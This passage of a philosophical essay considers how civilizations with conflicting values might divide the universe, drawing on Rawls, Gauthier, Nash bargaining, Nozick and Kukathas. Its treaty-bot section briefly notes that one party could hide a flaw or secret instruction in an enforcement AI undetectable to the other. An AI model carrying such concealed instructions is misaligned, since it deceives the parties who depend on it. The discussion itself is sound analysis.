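This compromise works because both sides can get part of what they want, which some doctrines do not allow. *Stratified Utopia* considers one that scores any future with suffering on Earth as −1 and every other future as 0. Its followers need no galaxies, and they would see no value in reducing the suffering by 99%. The paper acknowledges having no good answer to such cases.

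Sacred places can also be hard to divide. Tomasik notes that offering people money for a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more open to exchanging it for another sacred value. A group might therefore refuse to trade its claim to the Temple Mount for a thousand galaxies, but consider trading it for a concession on another holy site.

Distance makes these bargains harder to keep. Tomasik calculates that if representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster met at its centre, each round of negotiation would take about 110 million years, and nobody could easily check that distant regions were keeping their promises. He therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. The parties could assign each faction its own region, or agree on one compromise and send it everywhere. A single compromise would give nobody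 a reason to seize more territory, and it could include limits on practices that some parties can't tolerate. But it would give up much of the variety that makes separate civilizations attractive, and the settlers' values might still drift apart over billions of years.

A crusading civilization that pays its neighbours to end a practice needs to know that they have stopped. It also needs what Ord calls *counterfactual trust*, in this case confidence that they would not have stopped anyway. Even the neighbours may not know this, because they can't be sure how their own beliefs would have changed over the next thousand years. If other civilizations learn that the crusaders pay well, some may take up the practice so that they can be paid to stop.

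## Overlapping consensus without shared institutions

A civilization that takes up a practice so that its neighbours will pay it to stop is keeping to the bargain, but it isn't committed to it. Rawls hoped that citizens in an overlapping consensus would support the terms for moral reasons, and so keep supporting them when they no longer benefit from doing so. He thought such support develops through living together, which a division of the universe would end.

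### From truce to consensus

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, distinguishes a consensus from a truce by asking whether each group would still support the terms if it became dominant. By this test, toleration between sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants was only a truce. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough.

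Rawls's model of a real consensus has three kinds of supporter. Some belong to a religion that teaches toleration, some follow a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and the rest have no complete philosophy but think that the values of a fair political order normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three accept the same terms for different reasons, and none is waiting for the others to weaken.

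A consensus can begin as a truce. The 1987 essay goes straight from one to the other, but in *Political Liberalism* Rawls adds a stage in between:

- *Truce.* Groups reluctantly accept liberal principles because the alternative is endless civil war.
- *Constitutional consensus.* They come to accept basic political rights and democratic elections as right in principle. Their agreement is shallow, because it rests on no shared idea of what a society or a citizen is, and it covers little besides political procedure.
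- *Overlapping consensus.* The agreement deepens to include the idea of citizens as free and equal, and widens to cover other basic rights and economic justice.

Several things move people beyond the truce. Once a constitution puts basic rights out of reach of ordinary politics, nobody has to fear losing them at the next election. People begin to trust others when they see them doing their part on purpose, and this trust grows the longer the cooperation lasts. Most people also hold their doctrines loosely, so they can accept the terms without first checking them against their doctrine. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the doctrine and keep the terms. Rawls suggests this may be how some believers came to accept religious freedom, since it is "difficult, if not impossible, to believe in the damnation" of people with whom one has long cooperated fairly.

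The move from a constitutional to an overlapping consensus depends more on argument. A group that wants to change the law has to win over people who do not share its doctrine, so it must find reasons they could accept. Joshua Cohen, in *Reflections on Democracy's Fragility*, recounts Rawls's example of parties that did not do this. German parties before 1933 behaved like pressure groups, seeking benefits for their own supporters without making the broader arguments about justice needed to build a working majority. Citizens therefore never acquired a common allegiance to principles of justice, which Rawls thought was fatal to the Weimar Republic. On this view, families, schools and churches can't produce that allegiance by themselves.

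Rawls calls the result *stability for the right reasons*. *The Law of Peoples* defines it as stability that comes from citizens acting on a sense of justice acquired by growing up under just institutions and taking part in them. A society whose members obeyed only out of fear might be equally peaceful, but it would not be stable in this sense.

### What depends on a shared life

Two civilizations could agree on a truce and a border the day their ships first meet. The later stages of consensus take much longer, because people have to see each other keep the terms, argue with each other about them, and raise children under them.

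But the civilizations may not need a common government. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls expects separate peoples to develop trust if they honour the same principles over time and recognize each other's intention to do so. *Moral Psychology, Stability and The Law of Peoples* (2017) finds that the same moral psychology underlies the problem of pluralism in both that book and *Political Liberalism*. But Rawls's peoples trade, exchange ambassadors and can quickly find out what their neighbours are doing. So trust seems to require at least regular contact, which civilizations that meet once and then separate would also lack.

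Another disadvantage of value civilizations is that they may take their doctrines too seriously. In *Fractured Pluralism. The Prospects of Political Liberalism in the Age of Vibes*, Cíbik and Hardoš (2025) share Gaus's doubt that most citizens have a worked-out doctrine. They cite surveys from the 1980s in which 65% of Americans favoured expanding "assistance to the poor" while 80% opposed more spending on "welfare". They suggest that a consensus might consist of firmly held intuitions, though they concede that Rawls would worry about how easily intuitions change.

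This looseness helps people live together. A utilitarian citizen can be a good neighbour all her life without asking whether her doctrine would permit breaking a treaty, but a utilitarian civilization with superintelligent advisers will probably have worked this out before it signs. If it finds a conflict, it could still revise its doctrine, but Rawls expects people to revise their doctrines because they have come to value the terms by living under them.

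### Founders, joint reflection and correspondence

The civilizations' founders could supply some of what is missing. If they all grew up in one society with fair institutions, they would leave with a sense of justice and with friends on the other ships. Their descendants would have neither unless someone passed them on. Rawls compares the virtues of cooperation to capital, which loses value unless people keep renewing it. If the share of a civilization's members with a sense of justice were 95% of the previous generation's share, fewer than half would have it after 14 generations, and about 0.6% after 100.

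A civilization's institutions could slow this loss. Children in the settled civilization grow up as free equals and might readily extend the same fairness to strangers, while children in the hierarchical civilization learn that some people have no say in the rules, which prepares them poorly to treat other civilizations as equals. Founders who were digital minds might still be alive after 100 generations, but they would help only if their values had not changed.

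A second possibility is to reflect together for a long time before anyone leaves, a period that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls the *long reflection*. For Rawls's purposes, its main benefit might be that people would live under shared institutions while they argued, whatever they concluded. Living this way for centuries could allow a truce to become a consensus.

Waiting 10,000 years would lose only about 0.0002% of the volume that ships could ever reach, because the radius of that region is about 16.5 billion light-years and shrinks by roughly one light-year a year. Preventing anyone from leaving early to claim the best galaxies would be harder. People who expect to separate also have less reason to adjust their doctrines than Rawls's citizens, whose grandchildren will have to share a country.

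Civilizations could instead keep corresponding after they separate, but the speed of light limits how well this can work:

| Distance | Example | Time from question to answer | 30-year generations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | The Sun and the nearest star | 8.5 years | 0.3 |
| 100 light-years | Two fairly close star systems | 200 years | 7 |
| 100,000 light-years | Opposite sides of the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 6,700 |
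| 2.5 million light-years | The Milky Way and Andromeda | 5 million years | 170,000 |

These delays hinder conversation more than news. Once the first signals have arrived, a steady broadcast delivers a year's news every year, so each civilization can follow the other's history and see whether it kept the terms. But it can't ask about something suspicious and get an answer while the people involved are alive, unless they are very long-lived. Trade in ideas has the same limits, and trade in matter is even slower.

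Slow communication makes disputes particularly hard to repair. In *Stability and Resilience in Rawls's Political Liberalism*, Campbell (2022) distinguishes a system's ability to resist disruption from its *resilience*, the ability to adapt and recover. She argues that citizens who disagree about justice can restore their allegiance by appealing to a shared family of liberal ideals. Civilizations around neighbouring stars might manage this, but a single misunderstanding between civilizations on opposite sides of the galaxy could last more than 10,000 years.

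### Whether separated values drift apart

Forethought expects reflection to widen moral disagreement. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, which may be the only reason for their present agreement.

Suppose two civilizations start with the same values, and each one's values then move one unit in a random direction every century. After *n* centuries, the typical distance between them is √(2*n*), which is 14 units after 100 centuries and 141 after 10,000. If something also closed 1% of the gap each century, the distance would level off at about 10 units. The long-run distance therefore depends heavily on whether anything keeps pulling the civilizations together.

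Pressure to conform is one thing that now leads groups to change their values. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy but came under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Separation would remove such pressure, along with much of the need to please trading partners.

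Self-modification would make the differences between people larger. Some people might stay roughly human, while others enhance their bodies or upload themselves and take any of a vast number of forms. They might also rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. Greater power to reshape the world would also expose disagreements that poverty now hides. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires both want to cure diseases today. With enough technology, the first might prefer to create minds in undifferentiated bliss, which the second might value little because they have hardly any desires to satisfy.

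Separate civilizations may also converge on similar values. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their disputes are about facts that better science could settle. In World Values Survey data, societies tend to move from traditional to more secular values as they industrialize, and even most dictatorships now present themselves as democratic. If there are moral truths that any careful reasoner would discover, civilizations could converge on them without communicating, just as they would agree on which numbers are prime.

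Forethought accepts that moral realism, the view that moral truths exist, makes convergence of belief more likely. But people might find the truth so alien that it wouldn't move them, or they might avoid learning it if they expected it to motivate them. The historical trend toward convergence may have depended on trade and industrial economies, and might not continue without them. These seem good reasons not to count on agreement about what is best.

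An overlapping consensus requires much less agreement than a shared moral perspective would. Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, divides a moral perspective into six elements, including evaluative standards, categories for sorting the world, and predictions about each option's results. If each element has ten reasonable versions and people can combine them freely, there are a million reasonable perspectives. Even if everyone shared evaluative standards, 100,000 would remain. Gaus still thinks people could agree on basic rules, provided nobody tries to reach agreement by assuming that their perspectives are alike.

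Civilizations might keep agreeing not to attack each other while their ideals drift apart, because peace is useful for almost any aim. But a civilization that no longer has anything to fear from its neighbours loses that reason for keeping the peace, and by then it may no longer share its founders' moral reasons either. If the expanding civilization's descendants come to think that only total happiness matters, they will fail Rawls's test, which requires a group to keep supporting the agreement even after it becomes dominant.

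### Whether the founders can bind their descendants

Nobody born after the division will have agreed to it. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume denied that the consent of remote ancestors could bind their descendants to a government. Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law should expire after about 19 years, because he calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. Under Jefferson's rule, two civilizations 100 light-years apart would have to renew their treaty ten times during the 200 years it would take to send a question and receive an answer.

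Madison replied that the living inherit improvements made by the dead, and incur a debt by accepting them. His argument is fairly persuasive when applied to a division of resources. The expanding civilization's title to its own galaxies may come from the same treaty that protects the settled civilization's star. If so, a member of the expanding civilization can't claim the star on the grounds that she never signed the treaty and still keep her people's title to the galaxies. The argument is much weaker against a group that received almost nothing, since that group has little to lose by rejecting the treaty.

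In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls holds that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions that apply to them, whatever they have or haven't promised. He does not rely on ancestral consent, since none of his citizens agreed to their constitution. The parties in his original position also do not know which generation they belong to. On this view, the division binds later generations if its terms are fair to them as well as to the founders. A ban on attacks easily meets that condition. A permanent assignment of every galaxy is harder to defend, because some descendants will hold doctrines that nobody held when the founders divided the universe.

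Fair terms don't by themselves make the division stable, because they can bind people who have no inclination to keep them. That might not matter once civilizations can no longer reach each other, since nobody could then undo the division and an agreement at the outset would have been enough. But the expansion of space would take something like a hundred billion years to carry even the Virgo Cluster, a large group of galaxies about 54 million light-years away, permanently out of our reach. It will never separate the Milky Way from Andromeda, because gravity holds them together, so civilizations in these two galaxies would need a lasting consensus.

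The agreement that produced a division also matters more if nobody can undo the division. Forethought warns that early decisions could leave later generations unable to reach a very good future even if they tried. In Rawls's stages, a grudging truce can improve over time, but a permanent division made during the truce would preserve whatever the strongest parties could demand at the time.

The parties could reduce this risk by dividing the universe gradually. One per cent of the galaxies within reach is about 200 million, which is plenty for a first round. If they kept the rest in common while they continued to live together, they could see how the first settlements treated their neighbours and their own children before deciding who should have more.

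## Modus vivendi as a basis for coexistence

Later generations may lose the moral reasons for keeping a division, so the parties could look for terms that would hold without those reasons. A *modus vivendi* is such an arrangement, because each party keeps it out of self-interest. Rawls hoped that an overlapping consensus would replace this kind of truce, but several philosophers have since argued that people who disagree deeply can't expect anything better, and that a *modus vivendi* isn't as bad as he thought.

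### Rawls's treaty between rivals

Rawls explains a modus vivendi with the example of a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Careful negotiators choose terms that neither side would gain by violating, and they make sure both sides know this. Each state also wants to keep its reputation for honouring treaties, so it may resist small temptations to break this one. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

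Rawls objects that a peace based on interests lasts only while the balance of power makes it worth keeping for both sides. Suppose a treaty gives civilization A 0.7 of a disputed region and civilization B 0.3, while a war would leave A with 0.6 and B with 0.2. Both do better by keeping the treaty. If A then grows until a war would leave it with 0.75 and B with 0.05, A does better by breaking the treaty.

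The shift in power need not lead to war, because a war would still destroy a fifth of the region. Both sides would prefer to redraw the border, giving the stronger side, say, 0.85 of the region and the weaker side 0.15. A modus vivendi can therefore survive such a shift, but on worse terms for the weaker party. The settled civilization falls further behind every century, so it could lose through a series of peaceful revisions what it would otherwise have lost in a war.

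Rawls thinks a society can tolerate some groups that treat its terms only as a truce, provided they are small and likely to stay small. Everyone else can then be confident that power will remain with people who support the terms for their own sake. Nobody could be confident of this in a divided universe, because the expanding civilization might be a tiny minority when the ships leave and hold most of the settled galaxies a billion years later.

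Rawls also explains why he asks for more than Thomas Hobbes did. Hobbes appealed to people's fear of death and desire for comfort. He thought they had other motives too, but these were the only common ground in a country split between sects and classes. Rawls could build on three centuries of democratic thought and practice, as could founders who grew up in the same democratic society. Two civilizations that arose independently around different stars would be closer to Hobbes's situation, and might have little in common at first except that neither wants the other to destroy it.

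### What the defenders require

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British philosopher John Gray contrasts a liberalism that seeks one ideal regime for everyone with an older liberalism that seeks peace between different ways of life. He favours the older one because he thinks there are many good ways of life and no common standard for ranking all of them. Not all regimes that keep this peace will be liberal.

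Gray denies that this makes every settlement acceptable. Bacon (2010) explains in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that, for Gray, a legitimate regime must meet a universal minimum, which rules out genocide, institutionalized torture, religious persecution, the humiliation of citizens and a general failure to meet basic needs. The minimum still permits much that most liberals reject. For example, Gray accepts Singapore's ban on proselytism, which exists alongside freedom of worship, as a legitimate way to keep the peace. On his view, a treaty could presumably also ban the crusading civilization from broadcasting its arguments to its neighbours, although Rawls's law of peoples would allow such broadcasts.

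Bacon objects that the minimum brings back the universal standards Gray wanted to give up. People may agree that humiliation is bad and still disagree about what counts as humiliating. Gray answers that some experiences are terrible for all human beings, whatever they believe. This seems right about torture, but it need not extend to digital minds, some of which might be indifferent to deletion and might dread something no human has experienced.

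Bacon's other objection concerns believers in a universal religion, whom Gray describes as living under an illusion. Gray says he does not want to convert the world to his view of values. But he also thinks that rivalries dissolve when people accept that view, and that modus vivendi can't be separated from it. If peace with the crusading civilization requires it first to stop believing that its doctrine holds for everyone, the theory is not much help while that civilization still believes this.

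David McCabe defends something closer to an ordinary liberal state, but as a compromise that citizens can accept while still considering it less than ideal. In *Modus Vivendi Liberalism* (2010), he commits himself to "minimal moral universalism", a thin morality centred on human rights that applies to everyone.

In *Realism, Liberal Moralism and a Political Theory of Modus Vivendi* (2010), John Horton requires that the parties to a modus vivendi accept it, which excludes a regime that simply tyrannizes its population. He also thinks Rawls defines modus vivendi too narrowly. People can draw on shared customs and moral beliefs as well as self-interest when they make peace, and they may come to regard the result as legitimate even if they don't regard it as fully just. One of his examples is the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which set up power-sharing in Northern Ireland. An arrangement with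 this kind of support need not collapse as soon as one side becomes stronger.

Horton expects that people will rarely accept being treated in radically unjust ways. But people accept very bad terms when the alternative is worse, and those who negotiate a treaty may never consult everyone it affects. The rulers of the hierarchical civilization could accept a division on behalf of members who have no say in its laws.

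Fabian Wendt treats modus vivendi arrangements as just institutional tools for peace, some better than others. In *why compromise why peace*, an interview with Marshall, he says that peace is valuable even without justice, and that it is a more plausible candidate than justice for the most important political value. His example is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which left some crimes unpunished for the sake of peace. He distinguishes the laws that would be best from the laws that are acceptable when others disagree about what is best. A civilization could likewise believe that equal shares of the universe would be just and still have good moral reasons to accept a tenth.

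Wendt (2024) argues that compromise has no special moral limits of its own. The principles that forbid lying, stealing and killing apply to people who make compromises as they do to everyone else. He also allows that politicians sometimes have to make "rotten", or morally very bad, compromises.

To see whether acceptance has to be free of coercion, suppose the expanding civilization surrounds the settled civilization's star with its fleet. It offers to withdraw if the settled civilization gives up its claim to every other star, and the settled civilization agrees.

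This can be a modus vivendi on Horton's view, because he allows acceptance under duress and from weakness. The terms also seem to meet Gray's and McCabe's minimums, since the members of the settled civilization keep their lives, their religion and everything they need. Wendt could say that the fleet's commanders were wrong to threaten to kill people, but that the settled civilization was right to accept. So none of the four clearly requires acceptance to be free of coercion. They have good reason not to, because almost no real peace treaty would meet that requirement. But as a result, their minimums limit how badly a bargain can treat people and do very little to stop threats from determining who gets the resources beyond what people need.

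### How threats change a bargain

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash worked out what two rational parties would agree on if their agreement had to satisfy a few conditions. For example, they should leave no possible gain unused, and the units in which either of them measures its gains should make no difference. Suppose A and B both have linear doctrines and are dividing one unit of resources. If they fail to agree they will fight, which would leave A with *a* and B with *b*. This outcome is their *disagreement point*. The Nash solution gives A the share *x* that maximizes

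(*x* − *a*)(1 − *x* − *b*),

which is *x* = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. Each side gets what it would have had from fighting, plus half of what they save by not fighting.

The shares therefore depend only on the difference between *a* and *b*. B can improve its share by making a fight worse for both of them, as long as A would lose more than B would:

| If they don't agree | A from fighting | B from fighting | A's share in the deal | B's share in the deal |
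|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fight an ordinary war | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B uses a more destructive weapon | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| A answers with a weapon of its own | 0.35 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| B has no new weapon, but tortures minds that A cares about | −0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the second row, B gains 0.05 without using its weapon. In the third row, A responds with its own weapon and wins back half of that, so the two weapons together shift only 0.025 of the resources. But they raise the share of the resources that a war would destroy from 0.2 to 0.65. If one negotiation in ten led to war, the expected loss would rise from 2% of the resources to 6.5%.

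The last row is closest to what worries Forethought. B threatens to spend the 0.2 it would keep after a war on torturing digital minds. B doesn't care about these minds, but A thinks each unit of resources spent this way cancels out the good of five units it uses itself. If they fought and B carried out its threat, B would get nothing it values and A would get 0.6 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.4. The threat more than doubles B's share, from 0.3 to 0.7. A would keep more if it cared less about torture.

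In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. In an ordinary moral trade, by contrast, both sides think the deal improves the world. Forethought also suspects that people with the correct moral view will be less willing to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

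If people do carry out threats, the damage could be much greater. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things, or take fewer resources to produce. Forethought concludes that, on such views, a future could lose most of its value if groups used even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats.

A threat works only if the other side believes it. Once A has refused to give in, B would rather use its 0.2 for its own purposes than for torture, so A may think B is bluffing. B could bind itself in advance, perhaps by giving control of the resources to a machine that will carry out the threat. A could also bind itself never to give in, and B would then have no reason to threaten. If each binds itself before learning what the other has done, the torture happens.

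In *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018), Tobias Baumann proposes a partial defence against extortion. An agent could adopt an additional goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size, and care about it enough that anyone who wants to extort the agent will threaten to make the sphere. Little of real value is lost if someone carries out that threat. This would reduce the harm from threats but not the incentive to make them, because the agent may still have to make concessions.

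### Where the bargaining should start

We might therefore want to exclude some disagreement points. The economist James M. Buchanan (not the Buchanan who criticized *The Law of Peoples*) excludes very few. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he begins with people who have no law and divide their efforts between producing goods, seizing them and defending them. He calls the resulting holdings the *natural distribution*. With this as the disagreement point, everyone can gain by agreeing to disarm. Buchanan accepts that if some are much stronger than others, the agreement may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for slightly more than they had before.

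In *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier rejects this baseline and requires that nobody enter the bargain with gains they made by worsening someone else's position. He describes masters who agree to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides save the cost of whips and guards. But only the coercion made the deal attractive to the slaves, so once it ends, they have no reason to keep serving.

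Suppose that if neither side attacked the other, A would settle 0.5 of the region and B would settle 0.4. The last 0.1 lies between them, and neither can safely build there without an agreement. Buchanan's bargain starts from what each could hold by force, 0.6 and 0.2, which leads to shares of 0.7 and 0.3. Gauthier's starts from 0.5 and 0.4, which leads to 0.55 and 0.45. (He uses a different bargaining solution from Nash's, but it gives the same answer here.)

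Gauthier's terms are fairer, but A would get 0.6 by fighting and only 0.55 by agreeing. They are not a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense, because A needs some further reason to accept them. The reason in Gauthier's story about the masters is that people do not willingly keep terms they accepted only under coercion. That is a good reason as long as A depends on B's willingness, but A could ignore it if a machine could force B to keep its side of the bargain forever.

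Gauthier's baseline is also hard to apply to unowned galaxies. He decides whether A has worsened B's position by comparing it with how B would have done if A had been absent. If either of two linear civilizations were absent, the other would eventually use everything. Every star that one takes therefore makes the other worse off by this test, and the two baselines add up to twice the resources that exist. The test clearly excludes gains from torture or from burning the other side's stars, but it can't settle who should have a star that both want. The parties need a prior rule of ownership, such as Steiner's equal shares, to settle that.

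With equal shares as the baseline, A and B would each start with 0.5. Since both value resources linearly and want the same ones, they might have nothing to bargain about. In general, parties would need to bargain only over exchanges that benefit both sides, and nobody could improve their share by becoming more dangerous. But they would have to agree on the baseline while each still had something to fear from the others, or have moral reasons to accept it.

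### Treaty bots and easy defence

Rawls held that terms based only on self-interest can't be stable, even with "skilful constitutional design". He was thinking of devices such as the separation of powers, which people operate and can subvert. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that advanced AI may allow much more stable institutions. Their *treaty bots* are AIs that the parties build to enforce a permanent agreement. Because digital minds can be copied exactly, each new copy would be as committed to the treaty as the first.

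A treaty bot, an AI that enforces a treaty, might be able to enforce terms that no court could. Enforcing a ban on "cruel" treatment of digital minds, for example, requires judging which treatment is cruel. Bostrom and Shulman think that many uses of treaty bots would need an AI at least as capable as a human. They also suggest that AIs could arbitrate factual disputes, making it easier to agree on whether a party has broken the terms. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, so that parties who distrust each other could still trade.

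The parties first have to trust the bot. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways to achieve this:

- The parties build the bot together, in a form that both can understand. This fails if one of them could hide a flaw or a secret instruction that the other is unable to detect.
- The less sophisticated party designs the bot, and the more sophisticated party inspects and accepts it. This makes hidden instructions less likely, but it fails if the weaker party can't design a bot that is good enough for the job.

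If the settled civilization's engineers are far behind the expanding civilization's, both methods might fail. To avoid this, the settled civilization might want to finish the bot before it falls that far behind, or bring in a more advanced third civilization with no stake in the result.

A treaty bot also needs enough force to restrain a party that has grown. The expanding civilization, for example, would eventually be stronger than any fixed garrison. The parties could put a copy of the bot on every colony ship and give it control over some essential system, so that enforcement would grow as fast as the civilization. But the copies would all have the same weaknesses, so someone who learned how to disable one could disable all of them.

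Physical separation may make a treaty bot less necessary. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that defence may become easier than attack, in which case an early division of star systems could last indefinitely. This is plausible because an invading fleet has to carry its supplies for many light-years and use a great deal of energy to slow down at the end, while the defenders have the output of a whole star. The defenders could also threaten to wreck whatever the invaders came to take. If conquest is never worthwhile, Rawls's worry about the balance of power largely disappears, even if one civilization becomes a million times stronger than another.

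But attackers who only want to destroy don't need to slow down. A one-kilogram object moving at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as 3.3 million tons of TNT, and defenders would have little time to react after seeing it. So a star system might be fairly easy to ruin even if it is almost impossible to capture. The expanding civilization has little to gain from ruining a star it wants to use, but the crusading civilization might settle for destroying the people whose practice it hates.

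Easy defence also doesn't protect against the threat in the last row of the table, because B could torture minds in its own territory. If nobody can invade to rescue them, the threat becomes more credible.

Treaty bots have a similar drawback, because a machine that is certain to enforce a peace treaty could be just as certain to carry out a threat. Bostrom and Shulman think AI will more clearly help parties enforce agreements than reach them, since a party may do best by threatening to refuse a deal, and this brinkmanship sometimes ends in major losses. AI might also let parties commit themselves against such tactics. Whether AI does more to enable threats or to prevent them could depend on whether the parties ban extortion before anyone has built a machine to carry it out. Forethought is unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable, or whether every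 side would agree to it.

So technology could make a modus vivendi last, despite Rawls's objection that it won't, if defence is easy or the parties can build a bot they all trust. It would not create the moral support that Rawls wanted, which is a serious loss for citizens who have to make laws together but a much smaller one for civilizations that mainly need to leave each other alone.

### Permanent peace on unjust terms

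A peace that can't break down is hard to correct. In the second row of the table, B's more destructive weapon gained it only 0.05 of the resources, but that would be a billion galaxies if the parties were dividing all 20 billion reachable ones. In an ordinary modus vivendi, A might recover them when the balance of power changed, but if treaty bots enforced the border forever, neither A nor its descendants would ever get them back.

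*Instability and Modus Vivendi* concedes Rawls's point that modus vivendi arrangements are unstable, but treats this as a partial advantage, because nobody has to live under bad terms forever if the terms are open to change. It uses this argument to answer two charges that it considers more serious than instability: that such arrangements build injustice into institutions, and that they preserve the status quo. Someone who answers Rawls by relying on treaty bots to keep an arrangement stable can't also use this defence.

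However, instability is an unreliable remedy for injustice, because renegotiation helps a wronged group only if that group has become stronger. The settled civilization only gets weaker relative to its neighbours, so each renegotiation would probably leave it worse off. Such a civilization may do better with a somewhat unfair border that lasts forever than with a fair one that its neighbours can revise.

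However, the parties don't have to make everything permanent. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them. Treaty bots could enforce a permanent ban on attacks and extortion while the shares stayed open to review for a long time. If the review required everyone's consent, whoever had gained from a threat would veto any correction. The review would therefore need a standard set in advance, such as requiring a party to return whatever it gained by threatening to destroy resources or torture minds.

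Contract law similarly lets people cancel agreements they signed under duress. But courts can do this because they are stronger than the people making the threats. The parties to a division would have to give their bots comparable power, including the power to take back galaxies already settled. The parties are most likely to agree to this while none of them knows who will be able to make threats.

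## Exit and free association among many communities

A treaty between civilizations can protect each from the others, but it may not help a woman who hates the one she was born into. Some writers would protect her by making sure she can leave. They argue that if people can choose among many communities, each community may follow its own doctrine, even one that Rawls would call unreasonable. Their models are about communities on Earth, where moving takes days or months, and some of these models depend on exit much more than others.

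### Three models of free association

The last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world, including its people, by imagining it. But each rational inhabitant can also imagine a world and move there, and so can the inhabitants of that world. Nozick calls a world that people may leave in this way an *association*. An association is *stable* if no member can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would be stable.

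In a stable association, no group of members would do better by leaving together. Suppose you create a kingdom in which nine workers each produce 10 units of goods, and you take 4 from each. All nine will leave, because without you they would keep all 10. If your leadership raised each worker's output to 15, you could take up to 5 from each and they would gain nothing by leaving. Other associations would compete for such a useful leader, so Nozick expects members to receive about what they contribute, unless they all accept another principle, such as equal shares.

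As *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out, the model assumes that leaving a world or creating a new one takes no money or effort. In Nozick's practical version, which he calls the *framework*, many communities share one world, moving is expensive, and some communities try to hide the alternatives from their members. A central authority stops communities from invading each other, settles their disputes and enforces each person's right to leave. Within these limits, a community may ban books or restrict its members' sex lives, although a state may not.

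In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy with a state at the top. He would give groups no special rights to preserve their cultures, but would let them govern themselves illiberally as long as their members may leave.

In Scott Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. A united government, UniGov, bans war between the communities and stops them from harming each other through pollution and from broadcasting to anyone who doesn't want to listen. Anyone who wants to leave a community can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov's capital admits everybody. UniGov will destroy a city that tries to stop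 people from leaving.

| | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who protects exit | A central authority whose form Nozick leaves open | No single authority over all groups | UniGov, which has an army and embassies |
| Limits on how groups treat adult members | The terms members agreed to, and their right to leave | No slavery or physical coercion | No coercion to make them stay |
| Children | Someone must make sure they know the alternatives | Parents and groups decide | UniGov regulates their upbringing and teaches them about other communities |

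Nozick also classifies utopians by what they want for everyone else. *Imperialistic* utopians would force everyone into one kind of community, *missionary* utopians would only try to persuade them, and *existential* utopians just want their own kind of community to exist. The settled civilization is existential. The crusading civilization is imperialistic if it attacks and missionary if it only broadcasts its arguments. Missionaries are allowed in Nozick's framework, but in Alexander's their neighbours can block the broadcasts.

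Nozick's permission for illiberal communities probably does not cover a whole civilization. He argues that a kibbutz may require all its members to share their income, though a nation may not, because members of a face-to-face community can't avoid confronting people who break its rules, whereas citizens of a nation can. Members of a small community may also own its land jointly. A civilization spread over many star systems is not a face-to-face community. Its members might own its territory jointly, but this would require each member's agreement if the original claims to the stars belonged to individuals, as Steiner holds.

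### The argument from conscience

Kukathas's case for tolerating illiberal groups runs roughly as follows:

1. Conscience is the most important human motive. People suffer when they act against it, and some would rather die.
2. Nobody should therefore have to live in a way that they can't in good conscience accept.
3. Some people's consciences reject individual freedom or equality, so forcing their groups to respect liberal rights would violate their consciences.
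4. If these people may form groups and dissenters may leave them, nobody has to live against their conscience.
5. So outsiders should leave the groups alone.

Many liberals would object that people need the ability to examine their way of life. Kukathas replies with the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia. Policy's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003) summarizes the example: the fisherman knows little of the world beyond his area and may not be able to evaluate his beliefs, but he is physically comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that he may be better off insulated from challenges to his worldview.

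The example is a good reason not to make the fisherman question his religion, but a much weaker reason to let his village keep his daughter from learning about other ways to live. Kukathas accepts something close to this. He describes a village woman, Fatima, whose role is to be a wife and mother, and counts her as free even if she doesn't know she could leave, because she has not rejected her life. He also admits that his view would tolerate female genital mutilation and leave children "at the mercy of their groups", which he finds troubling. But he thinks letting a state decide what is morally right for people whose ethical standards differ is more dangerous.

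The hierarchical civilization would be acceptable on this view if its excluded members could leave. Kukathas's ban on physical coercion would give them some further protection, but its justification is unclear. Leslie Green observes in *Rights of Exit* (1998) that Kukathas's similar ban on cruel and degrading treatment seems unmotivated, given the rest of his argument. A group might consider cruel punishments a matter of conscience.

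### Who is able to leave

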